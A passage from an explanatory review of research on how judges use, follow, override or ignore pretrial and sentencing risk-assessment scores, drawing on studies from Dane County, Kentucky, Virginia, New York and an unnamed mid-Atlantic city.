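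Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout affected women and men differently. Without the printout, 21% of women were given cash bail, compared with 16% with it. For men, the shares were 26% and 28%. Only 400 of the cases involved women, so the drop among women could be due to chance. In a more complex analysis that compared people at similar risk, the gap between the sexes widened significantly for some groups, mainly when the researchers measured risk by new violent crime. They found no comparable effect on racial differences among men.

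### The recommendation against the commissioner

The commissioner decided every case in the trial, but researchers can estimate what would have happened if the recommendations had always been followed. This table sorts the 943 cases without a printout by the commissioner's decision and the recommendation the grid would have produced.

| | Recommendation: signature bond | Recommendation: cash bail |
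|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions. They were for cash bail in 344 of these 943 cases, and the commissioner imposed it in 238. The two matched in 659 cases, so the comparison depends on the other 284. In 195 of those, the recommendation was cash bail but the commissioner released the person on a signature bond, so researchers know what the person did next. In the other 89, the commissioner imposed cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst possible results of following the recommendations.

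New violent arrests occurred in about 5% of all cases. If the rate among the 195 was 10%, cash bail would have been the right decision for about 20 people and unnecessary for the other 175, so following the recommendation would have added a net 155 mistakes. Even if the recommendation was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would still have produced 66 more mistakes than the commissioner made. The result is less certain for new arrests of any kind and missed court dates, because they are more common.

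With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the recommendation alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail for all three outcomes, and to more mistakes overall when the outcome is new violent crime. They find no significant difference in false negatives, so the harsher recommendations did not clearly identify more of the people who later had one of these outcomes.

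This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a reader may disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore also weigh them differently:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{FN} + \ell \times \text{FP}$$

FN is the share of false negatives, and $\ell$ is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a signature bond followed by a violent crime or missed court date. For violent crime, the commissioner does better when $\ell$ is at least 0.35, which includes the case where unnecessary bail is only half as bad. For missed court dates, the commissioner does better when $\ell$ is at least 1.63. The researchers found no value of $\ell$ between 0.01 and 100 at which the recommendation was clearly better.

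These results apply to Dane County's recommendations and do not show that the commissioner predicted behaviour better than the score. Local officials wrote the grid, and a more lenient grid based on the same scores would have recommended less unnecessary bail. Under the definition of a mistake used here, cash bail also counts as correct for anyone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented it.

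Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when a printout would be most useful. Under their best rule, the judge sees it only when the missed-court and new-crime scores are both fairly high and the violence flag is on. This would lower the rate of mistakes about new arrests by only 1 percentage point compared with never showing the printout.

### Could the trial have missed a larger effect?

The trial may have understated how much the tool influenced Hanson. He told the researchers that as he got used to it, he got better at guessing what the printout would have shown in cases without one. If he used those guesses, the tool influenced his decisions in both groups of cases. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than the difference between a court that has the tool and a court that has never had it.

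Imai and colleagues tested for one kind of spillover by checking whether the share of cases with printouts on one hearing day affected decisions on the next hearing day. They found no sign that it did, but the test could reliably detect only large effects. It also wasn't designed to detect learning that builds up over months.

The number of cases can also make the result seem to apply more widely than it does. With more cases, the researchers could estimate Hanson's response more precisely, but they would still know little about how other judges respond.

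### Kentucky and Virginia

Studies of statewide reforms include many judges, but they have to separate the effect of the scores from the effects of everything else that changed, which can be difficult. In Dane County, for example, a rule from July 2016, ten months before the printouts arrived, cut the median time from booking to first hearing from 64.5 to 47.7 hours. Soon after the trial began, the county stopped requiring every defendant to take drug tests as a condition of release, and in 2018 it introduced mandatory text-message reminders for people under pretrial supervision. A before-and-after comparison would have combined the effects of these changes with the effect of the scores. The trial avoided this problem because the same reforms applied to both groups.

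In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed the kind of bail they set considerably but released only slightly more people before trial. Many still detained people the tool rated low risk. Over time judges returned to their old habits, and the additional releases came with more missed court dates and more pretrial crime. Stevenson's figures are averages over all cases, but Alex Albright found a larger effect among Kentucky defendants close to the cutoff between two risk levels.

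Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also often departed from the tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, age, marital status and employment were associated with lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice alone would predict.

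Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that the people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people who were more dangerous in ways the score didn't measure, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

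The influence of the recommendations declined over time in Virginia too, which is evidence against the worry that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves and defer to the tool. In Kentucky, decisions drifted back toward what they had been before the reform. If the judges had simply absorbed the tool's logic, as Hanson may have done, their decisions would have stayed different.

### What happens when judges follow the advice more often?

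A tool that gives good advice might still have little effect if judges follow most of its recommendations only some of the time. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges who followed the advice to different degrees. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Because of this variation, we can't assume that other judges respond as Hanson did.

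The judges who most often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. This difference is weak evidence of the tool's influence, because a lenient judge who never reads the score will still appear to follow many release recommendations by releasing many defendants.

Defendants assigned to the judges who followed the recommendations most had the same recidivism rate as defendants assigned to those who followed them least, and racial gaps in detention were smaller among the first group. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people without making the public less safe. This is plausible if the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. However, the comparison doesn't show that giving stricter judges a score, or urging them to follow it, would get them to release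 more people.

Agreement figures can still set an upper limit on a tool's influence. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release on a promise to return. Judges ordered such a release for 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. The recommendation can therefore have led to such a release for at most 26% of these Black defendants, and probably fewer, since judges would have released some of them anyway.

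### The pooled evidence

The largest pooled estimate comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and co-authors of 22 studies, none of them randomized. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, meaning that the odds of incarceration (the number of people incarcerated divided by the number not incarcerated) were 37% lower with a risk tool. At that ratio, a court that incarcerates 40% of defendants without a tool would incarcerate about 30% with one, and a court that incarcerates 10% would incarcerate about 6.5%.

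Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 40% to 30% would matter a lot if the tools caused it. Viljoen and co-authors judged that more than half of the underlying studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the strength of the overall evidence as low. Officials who adopt a risk tool often want to jail fewer people and change other rules at the same time, as happened in Dane County, so the tool may not be the cause of the fall. The same doubts apply to the meta-analysis's odds ratio of 0.85 for reoffending.

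The evidence on race is just as limited. A 2024 review of 21 articles by Lawson and co-authors found little sign that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but high-quality studies were scarce.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of the literature that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance. They selected studies through targeted searches, so the review is not exhaustive. They give the most weight to the Dane County trial, which they describe as a null result. That description fits the error rates, but Danser and colleagues report a significant shift in decisions from the full trial, so the effect on decisions can fairly be called "modest" but not "null".

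### Is there really no overreliance?

The conclusion about overreliance is less certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges often override the tools and that the tool's influence in Virginia declined. Both facts suggest that judges don't follow the tools blindly, but an override rate does not show how often judges follow wrong advice. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations can still follow many bad ones in the other 70%.

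Judges can rely too much on a printout even if their error rate stays the same. If it leads a judge to impose unnecessary cash bail on 30 people and stops her from imposing unnecessary cash bail on 30 others, she makes the same number of mistakes, but 30 people have to find money because she followed bad advice. This may have happened to some extent in Dane County. When the grid recommended cash bail, the commissioner imposed it more often with the printout than without, and many of those recommendations turned out to be unnecessary. The commissioner therefore probably relied too much on the printout in some cases, but the trial cannot show how many, because no one can tell which individual decisions the printout changed.

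An experimenter could measure overreliance directly by giving judges advice known to be wrong, but in real cases that would mean deliberately misleading a court that is deciding on someone's liberty. The court studies can therefore support, at most, the claim that overreliance was not common enough to raise the overall error rate by a large amount.

It is also unclear whether tools other than those in these studies would have similarly modest effects. Most risk scores add up a few facts about a person's age and record, which the judge can often find elsewhere in the file. The scores also predict only moderately well. According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who gets into trouble than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin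 flip and 1 is perfect. Judges may have changed their decisions only slightly because the scores added little to what they already knew.

A more accurate tool might influence judges more, but researchers have had little opportunity to test this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The high-quality studies also cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States. In Dane County, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer attended every first appearance and could argue against the risk score. Where defendants have no lawyer at that hearing, judges may hear fewer reasons to depart from the score.

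## When judges override a risk score, are they right?

The most direct evidence suggests that most judges who override a risk score probably make worse decisions than they would by following it. In one American city, about 90% of bail judges did worse by departing from the tool's advice, and about 10% did better. These figures cover only 62 judges and depend on an estimate of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

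### Why overrides are hard to grade

Researchers can check whether lenient overrides were right, but not harsh ones, because a harsh override puts the person in jail and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, which came up in Dane County.

Researchers can't work out how jailed people would have behaved by looking at released people with similar scores. As Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem*, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release. Suppose two men have the same high score, and the judge releases only the one whose sister promises to drive him to court. Researchers could learn little from his good behaviour about how the other man would have behaved if released.

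Some overrides also reflect a different view of how much risk a person's freedom is worth, and data on missed hearings can't settle that.

### What stricter and more lenient judges reveal

Many courts assign judges to shifts, so chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict or lenient judge. Each judge therefore sees similar defendants on average, and researchers can learn about the kind of people a strict judge jails from those a lenient judge releases.

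Suppose a tool recommends releasing the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Judge A releases 70% of this group, and 10% of the people she releases get into trouble. Judge B releases 90% of the group, and 12% of the people he releases get into trouble. The trouble rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend in a straight line to a judge who releases the whole group gives 13%, which is the estimated trouble rate if the court had followed the tool.

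Judge C also releases 80% of all her defendants, but she picks them herself, and 16% of them get into trouble. That is 3 percentage points worse than the tool's picks. The line is least reliable between 90% and 100%, because the few people whom even lenient judges detain may be much riskier than it implies.

Comparing Judge C with the tool at the same release rate also addresses part of the problem of judges' aims. If she ranked defendants as the tool does but preferred to release more of them, she would have the same trouble rate as the tool set to her release rate. Their trouble rates would differ only if she ranked defendants differently.

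### New York judges and after-the-fact predictions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. It uses New York City records of about 758,000 release decisions from 2008 to 2013, which include defendants' ages, current charges, criminal records and past missed court dates. The algorithm combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits defendants into groups, for example first by age and then by number of prior arrests.

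In one simulation, releasing people in the order of these predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These are alternative uses of the same improvement, so a city could not have both in full. The study uses "crime" mainly to mean missed court dates, the risk New York's statute focuses on. But Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

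The simulation pools many judges, so it can't show which ones predict badly. It also can't show whether some were pursuing other aims. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tested judges one at a time and allowed for a wide range of aims. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges he tested make systematic prediction mistakes.

He tests whether a judge ranks defendants in a way that no reasonable aim could explain. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, a judge releases some high-risk people, and 40% of them miss court. She also detains some lower-risk people, of whom at most 25% would have missed court, based on outcomes for similar people released by more lenient judges. She could have jailed the same number of people and had fewer missed hearings by detaining some of the first group and releasing as many of the second. Leniency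 towards the young can't explain her choices, because the test compares people of similar age. Private information can't either, because it should have helped her release the safer people.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the 25 busiest judges, each with at least 5,000 cases, so 20% means five judges. That share is the lowest of four estimates, which range up to 32% depending on which traits a judge may care about for their own sake. All four correct for the number of tests; without the correction, the range is 48% to 56%. The judges' clearest mistakes were in treating the riskiest and safest fifths of defendants too much alike, and no judge failed the test on defendants in the middle of the risk range.

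The test can still classify a value judgment as a prediction error. Single parents may be more likely to miss a hearing because of childcare, but jailing them may also do more harm to their families. A judge who released them for that reason would look like a bad predictor because the records don't include family circumstances. Rambachan shows that no pattern of decisions can count as a mistake without some assumption about which traits matter to the judge directly.

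Both New York studies compare judges' ordinary decisions with predictions researchers made afterwards. To find out whether overrides are right, researchers need a court where judges saw a score and decided against it.

### One city's overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such a court in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. About 16% of defendants had a new-arrest score of 6, which always produced a recommendation to detain.

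The recommendations had some influence, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detain. But the outcome differed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where the tool recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release. Some of those who stayed in jail despite a release recommendation could not pay the bail the judge had set, so the judge may not have meant to override the recommendation.

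Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest. $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated share if the court had released the same number of people in order of their risk scores. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the judge's departures from the ranking raised this share.

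The difference averaged 2.4 percentage points, which is about a 15% increase in misconduct. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool (with a margin of error of about 12 points) and that 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random (with a margin of about 28 points).

A rough calculation from the published averages makes the comparison with the tool believable. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released about 9 who would have been detained under the tool, and detained about 10 who would have been released under it. About 29% of those 9 went on to miss court or be arrested. For the judges' choices to do as well as the tool's, about 27% of the 10 would have had to do the same if released, nearly twice the 14% rate among the low scorers whom the judges did release. Judges who were very good at spotting hidden risk could have picked out such a group, but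 the estimates from more lenient judges suggest that these judges didn't.

The comparison with chance is less reliable. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those got into trouble, which is about 13 people per 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have raised this to 14.7 per 100. The 17 people in jail would therefore have added fewer than two, a rate of about 9%. That would mean the judges jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. A second extrapolation gives 13.5 per 100, which implies a rate of only about 2% among the jailed. That is hard to believe of a group in which about four in ten had the highest new-arrest score.

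The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds up better under other methods. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. Without using the random assignment, they could conclude only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

About 71% of the people released against the tool's advice came to court and had no new arrest. Those releases were justified in hindsight, so we can't conclude that 90% of overrides were wrong. The judges erred in choosing whom to release, because they could have released the same number of people with fewer missed court dates and new arrests.

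These results are compatible with the finding that Dane County's recommendations would have done worse than the commissioner. That comparison penalized the recommendations for being harsher than the commissioner, whereas Angelova and colleagues remove any difference in harshness by setting the tool to match each judge's release rate.

The hearings also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little. Judges who hear real argument from both sides might have better reasons to override.

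### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often than the other judges or limit their overrides to borderline scores. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts in the score, such as prior arrests. Angelova and colleagues therefore looked at how judges used information outside the score, including the defendant's address, the details of the charge, and notes on mental illness or threats to a victim.

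The researchers modeled how each group of judges usually decided, using only the facts that went into the score, and estimated how each group would have done if it had followed that pattern consistently. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so their additional considerations mostly added noise.

Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict trouble. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

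The groups also reacted differently after hearing a shocking case, in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a crime such as homicide or rape. Such an arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had granted the release. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants.

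Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They set money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. If supervision or treatment reduces misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at telling who was risky.

The "better" group can also include judges who probably did worse than the tool. The researchers put a judge in that group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse, so a judge with an 80% probability of having done worse would still count as better. The comparison is useful for finding patterns, but it doesn't show that every judge in the better group outperformed the tool.

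### Should judges have less room to override?

If most overrides make decisions worse, a court could require judges to follow the score more often. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in the city they studied, while keeping the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates as offences. Even the city's simple scoring system would achieve this. They estimate that a more sophisticated algorithm, like the one from New York, would have outperformed 95% of the judges.

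A narrower proposal would remove discretion only where judges make clear mistakes. Rambachan simulated this for the New York judges who failed his test. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases with the highest and lowest predicted risk never worsened results and improved them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people jailed. Letting it decide all of these judges' cases made results up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing the two harms. The case for limiting discretion is strongest for defendants whose predicted risk is very high or very low.

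One objection is that a strict rule would also bind the judges whose overrides help, and courts can't easily identify them in advance. Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges these were. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but that is a crude basis for deciding how much discretion to give a judge.

A judge's own record is more informative. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, though, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rank individual judges reliably. A court could use such records to give judges feedback, but if it used them to decide who may override, it would often choose the wrong judges.

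Accurate prediction is also only part of a just decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and that a tool may not predict what people care about. A high chance of missing court doesn't show whether the person needs a jail cell or a text-message reminder. This objection has less force in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The 90% figure also barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. At sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and the harm to the victim, a departure from a risk score may have nothing to do with risk.

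The records may be biased. Most of the misconduct in the mid-Atlantic data was new arrests, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as what people do. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, a tool trained on arrests will overstate their risk. A judge who corrected for this would look like a poor predictor, because researchers would check her predictions against the same arrests. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing. That weakens this objection, although people can also miss hearings because they lack transport or can't get time off work.

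Racial bias is another reason to worry about judges' discretion. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remains when they compare people with the same risk of misconduct. In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool tended to be harsher on Black defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool would have, and these judges were also more likely to predict well. Reducing discretion there would probably have narrowed the racial gap for most judges but widened it for the best judges.

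How often judges override a risk tool doesn't show whether they override it in the right cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining, but the better and weaker judges overrode it about equally often. A court that cites a high override rate as evidence of oversight shows only that its judges are willing to disagree with the tool.

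## Why do judges follow some recommendations and ignore others?

Judges follow recommendations partly because they learn something from the score, and partly because a recommendation protects them if the decision turns out badly. The best evidence for the second reason comes from Kentucky, where bail decisions changed after the state added a recommendation to a risk rating that judges already had access to. Judges also cite scores to defend decisions they would have made anyway, and some ignore the tools altogether.

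### Information

If judges use a score as information, it should matter most when they know little about the defendant, and it should matter equally whether or not anyone else in court sees it. Judges' own accounts fit the first prediction. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. One, whom Esthappan calls Williams, found very high or very low scores most useful because she would expect a middling score for most people. Another, Brown, usually looks for the reasons behind a high score, but he finds the number itself most useful when he has rushed into court without reading the file.

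*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides firmer evidence from Kentucky, where judges made bail decisions by phone within a day of an arrest. A pretrial officer, who works for the court, described the case to the judge and could mention the defendant's risk category, but the judge did not hear the score behind it. The officer calculated that score from 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending. Scores ranged from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 classed as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

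A person with 5 points and a person with 6 have similar records, but the judge heard "low" for one and "moderate" for the other. Judges were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to the person labeled "low". This gap existed before and after the state introduced recommendations, which never distinguished between low and moderate risk. Judges were therefore using the label, and they probably read too much into it, since one point is a small difference in predicted risk.

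Judges may also override a score because they know something it leaves out, as the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did. In Esthappan's study, Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack. She thought his high score, which came from a long criminal history, overstated the danger. She detained another man despite his low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine, and the tool did not count weapons. She may have been wrong about either man, but her reasons were specific to each case.

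### Cover

A recommendation can also change a decision without changing the judge's view of the risk. Voters and newspapers may blame a judge if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. If the recommendation was to release, she can defend herself by saying that she followed the official advice.

Albright puts this into a simple model. The judge requires money bail when

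$$p_m \times c_m > p_d \times c_d$$

Here $p_m$ is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested after release without money bail, and $c_m$ is the blame the judge would face for it. $p_d$ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $c_d$ is how bad that detention would be for the judge.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released, and she would suffer 10 units of blame if he did. Her expected loss from releasing him is 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which she would count as a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.5 and she chooses money bail. If a recommendation to release him lowers the potential blame to 7 units without changing her estimate of his risk, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and she releases him.

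### How Kentucky separated the recommendation from the prediction

Courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced predictions first. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. It included no recommendation for people at high risk. The scoring method stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

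The recommendation was much more lenient than existing practice. It applied to about 90% of cases, while judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. With the same predictions, the legislature could have set a much lower cutoff score and recommended release for far fewer people.

After this law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The risk categories were already available before the law, which suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk.

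Albright also compared people just below and just above the cutoff for high risk. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap, because people above the cutoff also had a worse label and more often had a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of people just above the cutoff without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 40%.

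The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk category, which had been optional, so some of the measured effect may come from judges hearing the category for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright compared the gap at the cutoff between low and moderate risk before the law (7.9 points) and after it (9.9 points). If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. In a 2024 draft, Albright had estimated a 50% increase near the cutoff.

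The true uncertainty is wider than that range because the range treats the gaps at the cutoffs as exact. The data from before the law cover less than three months and include few high-risk defendants. Still, the larger comparison also points to a real effect, as does a test on people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

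### Was it cover or obedience?

The Kentucky study is strong evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions separately from the prediction, but weaker evidence that judges followed it because it protected them from blame. The recommendation was in a statute, so judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature asked. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, which made release slightly easier than money bail.

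The increase among people with no risk factors fits obedience at least as well as cover, because these defendants were unlikely to embarrass the judge and she had less need for cover. A better test would compare cases by how visible a mistake would be. A judge who wants cover should respond more strongly to a recommendation when the charge is violent or an election is near, while a judge who simply obeys the law should respond about equally regardless. Albright's main analysis does not include this comparison.

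Judges worry about blame. One judge Esthappan interviewed described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone who then hurts another person. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a man committed a lethal crime after being released on low bail. The district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Releasing someone against a recommendation to detain can therefore put an official's career at greater risk than releasing them when there is no recommendation.

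The public may be less punishing than judges fear. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two survey experiments on three representative American samples, which found no support for the worry that judges will be punished for departing from an algorithm's advice. Judges may still follow the advice to protect themselves, because they act on the blame they expect, and an angry newspaper or a rival candidate can do more damage than the average survey respondent.

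The recommendation was effective in Kentucky only up to a point. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

### Uneven responses and a wider racial gap

Kentucky's judges also responded unevenly. In the 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, those rates were about 31% and 30%, respectively. After it, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

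Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating their Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, that difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants changed their decisions less, with the response about 4 points weaker for every 10-point increase in that share.

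Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. That is possible, but those places also differ in other ways. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, and the link between the racial makeup of a judge's defendants and her response to recommendations is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether the county is rural. The evidence that white defendants benefited more is therefore stronger than the evidence for Albright's explanation.

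### Justification

A judge can also decide first and then use the score to justify the decision. This differs from cover, because a judge who needs cover would have decided differently without the recommendation. If a judge uses the score only as justification, hiding it would change her stated reasons but not her ruling. Justification can't fully explain what happened in Dane County, where the printout changed the commissioner's decisions.

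Esthappan's study, which combines the interviews with 50 hours of observation in one Midwestern court, gives the best description of this practice. Judges opened most hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. They then cited the score when it supported their decisions. When it didn't, they routinely said they were ruling "despite" the score and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

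Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to legitimize punitive conditions. There is good evidence that judges cite scores selectively, but weaker evidence that they do so mainly to support punishment. In one of the clearest examples, Judge Hall said he sometimes defends leniency by pointing to a favourable risk assessment when a victim wants the defendant locked up. Judge Garcia set aside a low score when she detained the man with the extended magazine, so the score did not help her justify the harsher decision.

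Judge Hall may also have used the score as cover for a decision he would have made anyway, in which case it only gave him a better way to explain the release to the victim. But if he would have given in to the victim without the score, it changed the outcome. Interviews can't show which happened, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure how judges' use of scores affects release.

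### Resistance and workarounds

Some judges don't use the risk tools available to them, so the tools can do little to inform or protect them. Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered its development. The instrument predicts reoffending from facts such as age, gender, prior convictions and the type of offence (Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). When the predicted risk is low or high, it recommends that the judge get more information, usually a report on the defendant's background.

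Judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Pruss concludes from interviews with judges and other court officials that the main causes were organizational and had little to do with distrust of technology. The recommendation may have been part of the problem. It proposes more paperwork instead of a sentence, so it gives a lenient judge little protection. Probation officers called the instrument an unnecessary burden.

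Other judges object to scores because they feel the scores diminish their work. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares criminal courts with newsrooms, where editors use software to track readers' clicks. Her fieldwork covered three American courts and one French court, according to Stanford News (2017), and she found that people in both professions used similar strategies to limit the effect of algorithms on their daily work. Judges in one Southern courtroom saw the scores as oversight that devalued their professional skill, and they effectively ignored them.

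These two kinds of resistance call for different remedies. A court might overcome organizational neglect by delivering the score at a more useful time, but that would not persuade a judge who finds the tool insulting. A judge who ignores the score for either reason would make the same decision if the score were different. Fieldwork can't confirm this, because a judge who says she ignores the score may still be influenced by it.

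Staff can also change the recommendation before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate the risk score and can formally override the resulting recommendation if they explain why to the court. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Some get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating circumstances in writing.

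Others adjust the score itself. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would go back and change the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the result changed. Even without tampering, officers apply the rules differently. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a person had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

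Some officers override recommendations to protect themselves. One recommended against release for people charged with rape, even when the tool favoured it, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime. "Let the judge override me," the officer said. The harsher recommendation passes the risk of blame to the judge. Such overrides also make it harder to interpret figures on how often judges agree with the tool, because a judge who appears to follow the tool may be following a cautious officer.

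### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

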